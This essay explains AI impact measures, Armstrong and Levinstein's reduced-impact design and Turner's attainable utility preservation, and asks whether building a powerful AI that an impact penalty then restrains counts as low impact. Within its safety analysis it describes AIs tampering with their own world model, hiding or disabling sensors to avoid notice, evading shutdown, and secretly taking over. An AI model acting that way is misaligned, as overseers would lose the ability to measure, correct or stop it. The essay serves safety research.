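# Is building a powerful AI a low-impact act if an impact measure then restrains it?

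## What an impact measure compares, and where the difficulty lies

An impact measure is a rule for calculating how much an action, a plan or the existence of an AI system changes the world. AI safety researchers have worked on such rules since about 2015, hoping to keep powerful systems from doing great damage. In the usual design, the AI tries to maximise its task reward minus a penalty, which is its impact multiplied by a weight. The weight sets how much task reward the designers will give up for a less disruptive system.

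Most proposals calculate impact by comparing the actual world with one in which the AI is absent or idle. This comparison becomes awkward when the act being scored is building a powerful AI that the same measure will then restrain.

### Why limit an AI's effect on the world

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from goals that sound harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, cure this person's cancer. A weak system would pursue them more or less as its owners intended. A very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or remove the cancer cells by killing the patient. Preventing this by adding conditions to the goal (do not kill anyone, do not imprison anyone, and so on) requires a list that grows with the system's power, and people have to think of every entry beforehand. Limiting how much the AI changes the world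 would make the list unnecessary. An AI under such a limit would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things alone, even if its goal was a bad one.

Correcting an AI's goal after it has acted may be too late to prevent damage. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward wrongly. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but doing so doesn't repair the equipment.

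More recent theory supports the general worry. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy for what people want will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. In the same model, if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, even a modest proxy gives better results than people get today. The constraint resembles an impact penalty because it keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of an agent with no information about the goal, but the paper does not test an impact penalty itself.

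Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why such a limit might be easier to write down than a full account of human values. If an AI is asked to paint all cars pink, nobody wants it to use self-replicating machines that keep replicating once the cars are done. To rule this out as a *bad* side effect, the AI needs to know what people count as bad, which is a long and fragile list. A rule to have few side effects might have a simple core that applies to both painting cars and curing cancer, but nobody has yet found a version without holes. According to *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, impact penalties are not meant to be a complete solution to alignment, which is the obvious reply to critics who complain that they leave some problem unsolved.

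People mostly look for unwanted effects of current AI agents by testing them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives the example of ToolEmu, which replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that testers can find risky actions without causing harm. An impact measure would instead be part of the agent's objective.

### Attainable utility

The most direct way to measure change is to compare physical facts, such as where things are and how much matter has moved, but this quickly goes wrong. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, repeats Armstrong's argument, in which an AI calculates that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. By this measure, killing every human being would count as a much smaller change, because it moves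 far less mass.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Alexander Turner proposed a different quantity, attainable utility, which is how well someone could achieve a given goal from a given situation if they tried. He illustrates it with money, distinguishing the dollars a person has from the most additional dollars she could get within a year.

A taxi driver has 200 dollars in her purse and could earn 40,000 more in the coming year, but then she loses her licence. She still has the 200 dollars and almost nothing physical has happened, but the amount of money she can get has fallen sharply. Kaj Sotala gives an example of the reverse in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), a post that Turner published under the name TurnTrout. If a pile of money on the moon were moved to Alpha Centauri, the physical change would be immense, but it would make no difference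 to what Sotala could buy, since he could not get at the money in either place.

The words "if someone set out to" are important. The taxi driver may plan to spend the year on a beach, but her attainable earnings are still 40,000 dollars, because the figure describes what she could earn if she tried.

Turner's own measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises both gains and losses in attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals other than the AI's task. Turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact because it uses up what every other goal would need. Inventing a powerful, widely applicable optimisation algorithm also has a large impact because it makes its owner better able to achieve almost any goal, whereas improving one algorithm for one job has little impact. On this view, a gain in general ability has an impact before anybody uses it. *Calibrating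 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and replaces its fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts as the system runs.

The measure depends on whose attainable utility it sums. Humanity's is closest to what people care about, but Turner thought it too complicated to use and took the AI's own as a proxy. A commenter on his 2019 post, riceissa, objected that an AI that had to judge its impact on people would need a detailed understanding of human values, which impact measures were supposed to spare their designers from having to provide. Matthew Barnett replied that a slightly wrong set of auxiliary goals need not be as disastrous as a slightly wrong main goal. He cited the finding in *Conservative Agency* that AUP tends to protect the correct goal even when the auxiliary set omits it. That is decent evidence, though it comes from small simulated grid worlds with a handful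 of objects.

### Three baselines

The baseline is the world that an impact measure compares with the actual world. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), explained in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline represents what happens by default and is used to filter out effects that the AI did not cause. She was correcting a reader who had made the easy mistake of taking it for a description of how things ought to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise treats the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of performance.

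Suppose a household robot knocked over a vase at nine o'clock. It is now ten past nine, and the robot is standing still beside the pieces. How large is its impact?

The never-created baseline is a world in which nobody ever built the robot or switched it on. The vase is whole in that world, so its loss counts as an impact. So does every effect of the robot's presence in the house, such as the money its owners spent on it and the neighbours' talk. Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline of this kind.

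The inaction baseline is the world in which the robot exists but has done nothing since it started. The vase is whole in that world too, so a broken vase counts as impact for as long as it stays broken. The robot's presence does not affect the score, because the robot is present in both worlds.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual world with the one that would result if the robot did nothing at this one step, with its past actions unchanged. At ten past nine the robot is already doing nothing, so the vase is broken in both worlds and the impact is zero. The robot received any penalty for the vase at nine o'clock.

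Many writers treat a world where the AI was never created and a world where it sits idle as the same. Krakovna remarks that one can see "doing nothing" as analogous to never deploying the AI, and Naiff and Goel put both under one heading. This is harmless when the question is whether a robot breaks a vase, but it matters when a machine's mere existence may change things. For example, a robot that has never moved still has an owner who could give it an order.

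Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove an incentive for offsetting, in which an agent cancels its own earlier impact. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to be thrown out. Under the inaction baseline the vase is destroyed, so the rescued vase counts as an impact for as long as it survives, and the robot does best to collect its reward and then throw the vase away. The stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to do this, because once the vase is safe, it is also safe in the world used for comparison.

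This can miss delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, a broken vase is already the default outcome by the time it lands, so there is no difference to penalise. Krakovna describes the standard fix, the inaction rollout, which forecasts what would happen if the AI did nothing from that point on. Comparing the forecast for a vase in the air with the forecast for a vase still in the robot's hand reveals the difference at the moment of release.

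Even with rollouts, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it behind itself, because the open door has become part of the baseline. Likewise, once a powerful machine is built, the baseline includes it from the next step on, so the measure can count the impact of building it only at the time of building.

Doing nothing can also cause harm, which makes it a poor baseline in some cases. For example, a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend leaves the road. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) acknowledges that the stepwise baseline does not penalize side effects that inaction would also have caused.

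### The act of building, the conduct and the unused capacity

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that could seize control of a country's power supply, one of the drastic actions the podcast AXRP (2021) mentions in introducing an interview with Krakovna. The laboratory has the AI filter spam, with an impact penalty strong enough that it does nothing else. After a year, there is less spam and the power supply is still running normally. Was building this AI a low-impact act?

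Part of the difficulty is that "impact" may refer to the act of building the AI, to what the AI does later, or to the capabilities it has but does not use.

The machine's conduct is easy to score, because it filtered some spam and the year otherwise went much as it would have if the machine had been idle.

The AI's unused capacity is harder to measure. A tally of physical facts leaves it out, because a power grid that the AI could seize but hasn't is physically unchanged. Attainable utility could include it, but the result depends on whose position it is calculated from. For the AI itself, Turner's definition measures how well a goal could possibly be achieved from its position, whatever it intends to do, just as the driver's plans for the beach didn't affect her attainable earnings. For the laboratory's staff, the AI is part of their surroundings, so what they could achieve with it depends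 on how it would respond to them. They can attain little more than before if it would refuse any order to touch the grid, but a great deal more if an engineer could delete the penalty in an afternoon. The result for the staff therefore depends on whether the calculation treats the restraint as fixed or as something a person could remove.

One can score the act of building by the events that follow or by the capacity it brings into the world. The quiet year makes the first score small, but the second may be enormous. Turner's 2018 post lists a related problem among its open questions and credits it to a commenter called cousin_it. Some plans have a low impact as a whole even though their opening steps, taken alone, have a high impact. Building a powerful machine and then restraining it may be such a plan. Turner wanted a formulation that would deal with these plans and still be shutdown-safe,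 meaning that it penalises any plan that would do great damage if someone switched the AI off halfway. These aims are in tension, because a measure that allows the opening step on account of later steps relies on those steps taking place.

The choice matters in practice if the laboratory uses the measure to decide whether to build. Its forecast shows a year of filtered spam, because the machine in the forecast obeys the penalty. The score is therefore low, and the laboratory goes ahead. But the score is based on the assumption that the penalty works, so it can't be evidence that the penalty works. If the penalty has a loophole that nobody noticed, the forecast is wrong when the laboratory most needs it to be accurate.

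It is reasonable to count safeguards when estimating risk, as an engineer does when she includes the containment building in her estimate of a nuclear reactor's danger. But she has separate evidence about the concrete, whereas the laboratory uses the same impact measure to restrain the AI and to score the decision to build it. The laboratory could assume the restraint has some chance of failing, say one in a thousand, and add the expected damage to the score. That would help, provided the estimate of that chance did not come from the measure itself.

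Armstrong and Levinstein identify a version of this worry within the AI. In their design, "the AI itself calculates" the penalty, using its own probability estimates. They consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too, but do not find it fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel add that such an AI has an incentive to alter its own model of the world until its impact appears low.

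An AI's estimate of its own impact can mislead even without tampering. Arbital describes a case, first noticed by Armstrong, in which two AIs are ready to do the same task, and each would do it if the other didn't. Together they may change a great deal, but each correctly calculates that its own work makes almost no difference, because its baseline is a world where the other does the work.

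## An AI compared with the world in which it was never switched on

The most precise version of the never-created baseline comes from Armstrong and Levinstein, whose paper is dated 2015 and appeared as a preprint in 2017. Their AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire that runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal switches the AI on. The AI's impact is the difference between the future given X and the future given not-X, in which the AI stays off.

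The gas makes sure that not-X can happen, and that it happens for no interesting reason. If the AI were certain to start, the probability of a future "given that it did not start" would have no meaning. If the start depended on whether the designers lost their nerve, a world with the AI off would also be a world with frightened designers, and the comparison would mix the two differences together. The blockage can be as rare as the designers like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is. (Designers whose signal failed would probably just try again, a complication that the authors leave to a footnote.)

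The wire also means that the measure counts only switching the AI on as creating it. In both worlds the laboratory has hired its staff, bought its chips and built the machine, and the only difference is whether the machine runs. Anything that the building work changed beforehand is therefore the same in both worlds and adds nothing to the score.

Once it is on, the AI maximises

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's reward for the task, R is its impact and μ is the penalty weight. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without great effort, so that no task reward is large enough to outweigh a large penalty.

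### Two ways to calculate R

Every act moves particles, and the differences spread. A particle-by-particle comparison would find the two futures completely different whatever the AI did, so the authors compare coarser descriptions. They imagine a list of millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on the whole list. R is the largest change in probability that switching the AI on makes to any one of these coarse worlds:

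R = max over w of | P(w given X) − P(w given not-X) |

The list can include facts that nobody cares about, such as those about Jupiter's moon Io. The idea is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on such a long and varied list. The designers leave out anything that depends directly on whether the AI is switched on, such as its own electricity consumption.

The formula has a weakness when the list is long. Each exact combination of a billion measurements is so improbable that a drastic change might not shift any single probability by much. Adding up the differences over all the coarse worlds avoids this problem, and Armstrong had used such a sum in an earlier post. The paper says that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well.

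Their other main version of R measures how much it matters whether the AI is on. The idea comes from Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can't predict the moves, but he knows that he will lose. Likewise, if there is a superintelligent AI, the most useful thing to know for predicting the future is what the AI wants. If an AI has low impact, knowing that it is on should do little to help people predict the future.

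To put a number on this, the authors take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores every possible future by how well it satisfies some goal. For each function u' they compare its expected score with the AI on and with the AI off, and R is the largest gap they find:

R = max | E(u' given S and X) − E(u' given S and not-X) |

S stands for any collection of other facts about the world. Trying many such collections helps reveal effects that cancel out on average, such as those of a policy that does good in wet years and equal harm in dry ones. The paper suggests having an AI choose the utility functions so that they probably cover everything people care about.

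These are expected scores, not attainable utilities, so they depend only on how likely each outcome is. Suppose a function gives 1 point if a country's electricity stays on all year and 0 if it fails, and the chance of it staying on without the AI is 95 per cent. If the AI could cut the supply but will certainly never do so, the chance is still 95 per cent and the function contributes nothing to R. The AI's power over the grid affects the score only if the AI might use it, or if people behave differently because they know about it. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI cuts the supply, the expected score falls by just under 0.001.

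### A worked example

Suppose the list contains a single measurement, whether the price of steel wire ends the year higher or lower than it began. Without the AI, each outcome has a probability of 0.50. The AI's task is to make paperclips, and it has three policies. It can idle, in which case a few traders still hear about the AI and move the price slightly. It can follow a modest policy and buy a few extra spools of wire, or an expansive policy and buy up the country's steel. The penalty weight μ is 10.

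| Policy | Price rises | Price falls | R | u | U = u − 10R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Modest | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expansive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.0 | −3.9 |

The modest policy wins. The expansive one earns five times as much from the task, but its impact is 49 times as large.

### Is the definition circular?

The AI's restraint is a result of the calculation, not an assumption behind it. The reasoning may seem circular because the AI has a low impact by behaving modestly, and it behaves modestly because the measure makes it keep its impact low. But for each row of the table, the AI takes a policy as given, forecasts what would follow from it and calculates R. None of these calculations depends on the penalty working, and the expansive policy gets its full 0.49. The AI compares the rows and chooses a policy only after it has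 calculated R for each.

This is hard to see in the paper's notation, which writes R as depending on X alone. The paper mentions the AI's policy only in a remark about a further version, where it says that the likely future "also depends on the AI's policy choices". In that version, an AI has low impact if an observer fifty years later would struggle to tell that it had ever been on. The paper compares such an AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record.

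The penalty works only if R is calculated in this way. Suppose the AI instead calculated R from a single forecast of what will happen once it is on, including a guess about which policy it will follow. The penalty would then be the same for every policy. The expansive policy would win with 0.9 if the AI expected to be modest and subtracted 0.1 from every score, and with −3.9 if it expected to be expansive and subtracted 4.9. Because the AI would choose the expansive policy in both cases, only the expansive forecast could come true.

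So the definition is coherent, but it scores the creation of an AI only in combination with the policy the AI then follows. Switching on the paperclip AI has an impact of 0.005 if it idles, 0.01 if it is modest and 0.49 if it is expansive. A laboratory that quotes the figure of 0.01 is therefore also predicting that the AI will choose the modest policy.

Armstrong (2013), in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, described a "master" AI that sits in a box and can act on the world only by writing the program for a "disciple" AI. After thirty minutes, a random process decides, with equal odds, whether the program is copied into the disciple. After an hour, an antimatter bomb destroys the box and everything in it. R compares the world after the explosion in which the program was copied with the one in which it was not. The task is worth 1 point if the disciple makes at least one paperclip.

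The master can leave the program empty, which scores 0 on both task and impact. It can write a disciple that makes a paperclip or two and little else, for a task score near 1 and an impact near 0. Or it can write one that escapes and turns the universe into paperclips, for much the same task score and a huge impact. The second option scores best overall. Armstrong assumes that this disciple could easily leave its box and that the box contains useful machinery. Its ability to take over the universe adds nothing to the impact penalty R as long as its program gives it no reason to try.

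### When the forecast is wrong

The modest policy scores well only if the AI sticks to it. Suppose there is a probability d that the paperclip AI will abandon the modest policy at the outset and switch to the expansive one. Averaging the two rows of the table gives an expected task reward of 0.2 + 0.8d and an impact of 0.01 + 0.48d, and so

U = 0.1 − 4d

Idling scores −0.05, so the modest policy scores higher only if d is below 3.75 per cent. An AI that knew it had a 10 per cent chance of switching would idle. If it wrongly put the chance at zero, it would choose the modest policy, whose true score is −0.3.

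Today's language models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked them to predict the results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, which suggests that they weren't drawing on any special knowledge of themselves. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. This is only indirect evidence, since an AI that plans by comparing policies might do better than a chatbot describing itself, but it does count against letting a present-day model supply the forecast.

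The forecast would also be wrong if the AI altered its own probability model. If the model assigned the same probabilities with and without X, R would be zero for every policy, and the expansive policy would score the full 1.0. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* pointed out that an AI with this incentive could set its probabilities to zero and then optimise the universe.

Armstrong's remedy is to define R as the output of a fixed piece of code. Tampering with the machine that runs the code then doesn't change R, as it would if R were defined as whatever "that box over there" outputs. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI might still alter how data are prepared before they reach the program. Also, as the AI learns more than the fixed program can represent, it may find harmful plans whose effects the program cannot predict, and R will not penalise those.

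A deeper problem is that U, unlike an ordinary utility function, depends on the AI's own probability estimates as well as on outcomes. Citing earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, the paper says that such goals are unstable, because an agent that has one will try to change it if it can. The paper leaves open what such a goal would turn into.

Naiff and Goel add that the measure can go wrong even without tampering. If an AI learns more about the world and revises its concepts, its idea of "low impact" may drift from what people mean by the term.

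### The cost of being noticed

In the table, idling has an impact of 0.005 only because people know that the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a box to remove this impact. It is meant to stop people from seeing whether the AI is on, whereas most proposed boxes are meant to stop the AI from acting on the world. With the box in place, any remaining impact comes from the AI's decisions.

The box can't hide an AI that does useful work. People who notice the work may report and discuss it, and "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests that this alone could affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. Success at the task also has effects that an impact measure could count. Arbital notes that an AI that cures cancer should not be penalised for patients noticing that they are well. A crude measure might lead it to kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

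Armstrong and Levinstein suggest not penalizing the AI for the results its designers want. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one instead if the AI is off. A year later, the designers announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. R then compares only worlds in which they announced success. With the AI off, that happens one time in a thousand, by luck. The AI is allowed to make success far more likely, but otherwise the world should look as it would have after a lucky guess. The designers therefore don't have to list every acceptable consequence of success. This method wouldn't work for a cancer cure that had no chance of appearing by luck.

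Without an exemption, the AI has a reason to hide. In the worked example, going unnoticed removes 0.005 of impact and so gains the AI 0.05 points, a quarter of what the modest policy earns from its task. A commenter called CCC suggested that Armstrong's disciple might disable sensors so that nobody learned of the paperclip. Armstrong replied that in his set-up people do not observe the AI and are very unlikely to detect the paperclip.

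Another commenter suggested a worse case, in which the disciple makes its paperclip and then secretly takes over the universe so that nobody ever finds out. Armstrong answered that a secret takeover would score as high as an open one, because the score depends on whether the AI can tell its future from the one in which it was never switched on, and it would know that it had taken over. His answer holds if R distinguishes between worlds as finely as the AI does. It fails for the later paper's list of measurements if the AI takes control but keeps every measurement at the value it would otherwise have had. A very powerful AI could set the measurements to any values it liked, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, so the list has to detect a takeover while the AI is still gaining power.

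### Weather and breakfast

Some effects are large but unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, changes his mind and elects Alice instead of Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a high impact, because many other small events could have swung such an election.

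Their measure gets this result by using probabilities estimated in advance. If the AI can't tell how apricots will affect the vote, Alice's chances are the same with the AI on as with it off, and R is unaffected. If the AI knows the voter well enough to predict the effect, the same breakfast could move Alice's chances from 0 to 1. The score should then be high, since an AI that can predict the vote can choose the winner. But their reason for excusing the AI was that the election was close, and it is just as close when the AI can predict the vote.

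Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable effects might allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A good list of measurements would deal with that example, because the AI could predict a rise in the death rate without knowing the victims' names. The objection still applies to harm that the AI cannot foresee at all, or that the list leaves out.

A better forecaster can see more consequences of everything it does, so R rises. In 2013 Armstrong regarded this as a safety feature, because a master AI that turned out cleverer than expected would leave the disciple's program empty and do nothing. Arbital describes the opposite danger, that if every option has the maximum impact, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them and the AI acts as though there were no penalty.

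Which of these happens depends on the score for doing nothing. In the 2013 set-up, an empty program has an impact of exactly zero because the disciple never starts. In the 2015 design, an idle AI is still running and giving off heat. If it could trace the effect of that heat on next year's weather, it would find that idling, too, changes almost everything. Its penalty would then be near the maximum for every policy, and the task reward would determine which one it chose. The 2015 design avoids this only by relying on the assumption that such small effects are indistinguishable from noise.

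### Setting the weight

Even with a perfect R, the designers have to choose μ. With the figures in the table, the AI picks the modest policy if μ is between about 1.7 and 40. It buys up the steel if μ is lower and idles if μ is higher.

If any useful work by the AI makes headlines, the impact of the modest policy rises from 0.01 to 0.20, and the AI no longer chooses that policy at any value of μ. It chooses the expansive policy when μ is below about 2.06 and idles when μ is above that. Designers who cautiously lowered μ from 100 would see the AI do nothing for a long time and then buy up the country's steel. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of such a sudden jump and think that in many cases there may be no safe setting.

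This problem can arise with any weighted sum. On a graph of task reward against impact, the modest policy now lies below the straight line from idling to the expansive policy, so one of those two scores higher whatever the weight on impact. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) notes that some good compromises between objectives lie in such "concave" regions, where no linear weighting ranks them highest.

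The designers could set a limit on impact instead. If they told the AI to earn as much as possible while keeping R below 0.25, it would choose the modest policy even with the headlines. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies such methods, which need only an order of importance and a threshold. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) suggests that ranking objectives by importance might help restrict an AI's influence, but cautions that this suits only objectives that people are unwilling to trade off. Ranking low impact first without a threshold would make the paperclip AI idle. With a threshold, the designers must know that an impact of 0.25 is safe and 0.49 is not, which is hardly easier than knowing the right μ.

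Armstrong and Levinstein say that R has no upper limit, but in their coarse-grained version R is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the largest possible penalty is μ. This limit may be an advantage. Arbital recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky was horrified by a proposed penalty that could grow almost without limit in some imaginable universes. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny chances of a gigantic penalty.

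A weight found by trial and error may look safe when it isn't because, as Naiff and Goel point out, the AI may know of long-term effects that people don't foresee. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* raises its weight after each observed loss, which helps only when people notice the loss and survive it. There is also little practical experience with impact measures. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), existing measures apply mainly to simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require a view of the environment's state that an agent in the open world does not have.

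## An agent that compares each action with doing nothing

Armstrong and Levinstein's AI compares the world in which it is running with one in which it never started. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) more narrowly compares each action with doing nothing. Before acting, the AI estimates what it could achieve afterward in each case, and AUP penalizes the difference. The AI is running in both cases, so the comparison doesn't help decide whether anyone should have switched it on.

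### The 2018 version

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner treats a goal as a utility function u, which gives every possible sequence of the AI's actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The attainable utility of u is the score the AI would get over the next m steps if it chose the best action for u at every step, averaged over what it might observe. Neither the AI's real task nor the penalty is part of this calculation. If someone shuts the AI down, its observations stop and every goal has an attainable utility of 0.

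In its ideal form the measure uses every goal that a computer program could express, which is far too many for a real machine. The penalty for an action is the total change in attainable utility across these goals, some of which carry more weight than others:

Penalty = weighted sum over all u of | attainable u after acting − attainable u after doing nothing |

An AI usually plans several actions ahead, and Turner's method scores them one at a time. Suppose the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down. To score opening the door, the AI compares idling for three steps with opening the door and then idling for two. To score crossing the room, it compares opening the door and idling for two steps with opening the door, crossing and idling for one. In each case, the AI compares what it could achieve after the last step, so that slow effects have time to appear. It also makes the comparison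 immediately after the action, to catch temporary changes such as a brief self-improvement, and applies the larger penalty.

The designers need some way to tell whether a penalty is large or small. Turner's solution is to give the AI a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for using the device is the unit of impact, and the designers allow the AI a budget of N units. If u is now the AI's own task, it maximises

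u′ = u − (total penalty of the plan) / (N × unit)

Suppose that making a paperclip changes the weighted sum by 0.0001 and that N is 20, so the allowance is 0.002. The task can earn at most 1 point. Buying a spool of wire might change the sum by 0.0005, for a penalty of 0.25 points. Taking over a factory might change it by 0.05, for a penalty of 25 points. The AI never takes an action with a penalty above 1 point, because it would score higher by doing nothing, which has no penalty.

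An AI could loosen this limit by making the paperclip device more disruptive. Turner therefore puts a prohibitive penalty on any action that the AI expects to raise the unit, and always uses the smallest positive unit calculated so far. The designers would begin with a small N and raise it slowly until the AI became useful. Abram Demski objected that greedy people would abuse this scheme. Turner agreed but knew of no automatic way to find the lowest budget that was both workable and safe.

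### The shorter formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli simplified the measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, which went through three versions between February 2019 and June 2020. Their AI maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here, s is the current situation, a is an action, ∅ is doing nothing, R is the reward for the task, and λ is the penalty weight. Both sums run over a finite list of auxiliary goals, numbered by i. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

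The sum on the bottom is called the scale. It is there because goals have no natural units. Doubling all the rewards for a goal doubles every Q without changing how an AI should pursue the goal.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the shelves full and keeping the floor clean. After doing nothing, it could attain 10 for the shelves and 6 for the floor, so the scale is their sum, 16. Carrying a box across the room would change these figures to 10.2 and 5.9. The changes add up to 0.3, and dividing by the scale and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.013. Taking control of all the other machines in the warehouse would raise the figures to 15 and 9, for a penalty of 0.335, even though both goals would become easier to achieve.

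"Doing nothing" in this formula lasts only one step. After that, the robot in the comparison pursues the auxiliary goal as effectively as it can.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner's 2018 post includes a theorem he calls "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well the AI could achieve one goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the AI could achieve at least one other goal. Suppose an action makes a goal u more attainable. The AI must then expect some sequence of observations that scores highly under u to be more likely. Any other goal under which this sequence scores highly also becomes more attainable, and at least one such goal exists. Similar reasoning applies when u becomes less attainable. If the penalty covers every computable goal, the AI therefore cannot improve its prospects for the task without incurring some penalty.

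The theorem doesn't establish how large the penalty will be, and Turner acknowledges that it doesn't prove that AUP penalises every high-impact action. It also depends on the full set of goals, and a list of thirty random goals may not include the one that changes. The proofs in the later paper concern only the learning algorithm's convergence to stable values.

DeepMind Safety Research's *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares several impact measures, which can penalise either all differences or only decreases. Turner and colleagues give a reason for penalising an AI when it becomes more capable as well as when it becomes less so. Suppose a factory robot expects someone to shut it down if it does nothing. By hiding, it could stay on and keep pursuing almost any goal, so its attainable utilities would be higher than if it did nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would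 not discourage it from hiding, but the absolute values in the formula penalise the increase too.

The auxiliary goals also make AUP a measure of power. Turner suspects that their content hardly matters for an advanced AI, because power helps with nearly all of them. He suggests using a single goal that is satisfied whenever the AI is still on.

But the power in question is the AI's own. In a comment on Krakovna's post about baselines, Turner notes that AUP would miss a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the break wouldn't change what the AI could attain. He cares more about using impact measures to stop an AI from seizing power than about protecting vases. Koen Holtman replied that, in his view, seeking power becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals share a world, so a theory of power needs at least two players. Turner thought a minimal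 design only had to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself.

### The power an AI starts with

The AI in the earlier example could seize a country's power supply but only filters spam. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure gave no weight to an ability that the AI would certainly never use, but attainable utility counts it in full.

The ability then cancels out. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to control as much electricity as possible, and the AI could attain 0.9 for it after doing nothing. If it filters a message first, it could still attain 0.9, so the difference is zero. In general, if the AI's existing power adds an amount P to both sides, it drops out:

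|(x + P) − (y + P)| = |x − y|

The impact measure therefore doesn't penalize the AI's starting power, however great it is. The AI was created before the first comparison, and no later comparison includes its creation. Turner's post does not state this, but it follows from the formula.

Applying the shorter formula to the moment an AI is switched on doesn't solve the problem. An AI that is off can attain nothing, so every Q is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Dividing instead by what the AI could attain once it was on would give a ratio of 1 for every AI, however powerful it was. Dropping the scale would give more powerful AIs larger scores, but then the designers would have to choose units for the goals.

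The scale also reduces the penalty on further gains for an AI that is already powerful. Suppose a second warehouse robot could attain 100 for the shelves and 60 for the floor. If it gains the same 5 and 3 points by taking over the other machines, its penalty is 0.0335, a tenth of the first robot's. The formula gives the same result whether the figures are large because of the units chosen or because the robot is very capable. Turner and colleagues also let designers scale by the penalty for some mild action, which is closer to the paperclip unit of 2018.

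Turner discusses a more extreme case, an AI with a solar system's worth of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Because the AI keeps recalculating the unit of impact, he expects the penalties to stay roughly the same and the budget to allow about as much impact as before. The AI might still make several times as many paperclips, because it could use its budget more efficiently.

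AUP does not penalise the AI for having the computronium, because the AI already has it when the calculation begins. Building the hardware would have greatly increased the AI's ability to achieve almost any goal, and Turner conjectures that AUP penalises general self-improvement steeply. The same hardware therefore has a large impact if the AI acquires it but none if the laboratory provides it. Elsewhere in the post, Turner argues that an AI with a bad model of the world is unlikely to do much damage, "assuming we don't initially put the agent near means of great impact". AUP does not ensure that the designers meet this condition.

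The same problem affects his answer to the Omni Test. To pass this test, a measure must score any plan that would greatly influence the future as high-impact, even if the AI suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. Turner takes perfect control to mean that the AI can move the universe from any arrangement to any other and remain omnipotent. Every effect is then reversible, so making a paperclip doesn't change what the AI could achieve, and the unit of impact is zero. In this case, a failsafe in AUP gives every action except doing nothing a prohibitive penalty, so the AI does nothing and AUP passes the test.

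Turner calls this result trivial and unrepresentative, but it is informative here because an omnipotent AI that does nothing scores zero. The AI may have become omnipotent a moment earlier, and the measure starts counting only after that event, which people who knew about it would probably consider the most important in history.

### Where to begin the comparison

AUP's designers could have used an earlier baseline. The table compares the stepwise inaction baseline that they chose with two others.

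| Baseline | Comparison world | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the AI began | Stop other people and natural processes from changing anything |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | Undo its own useful work |
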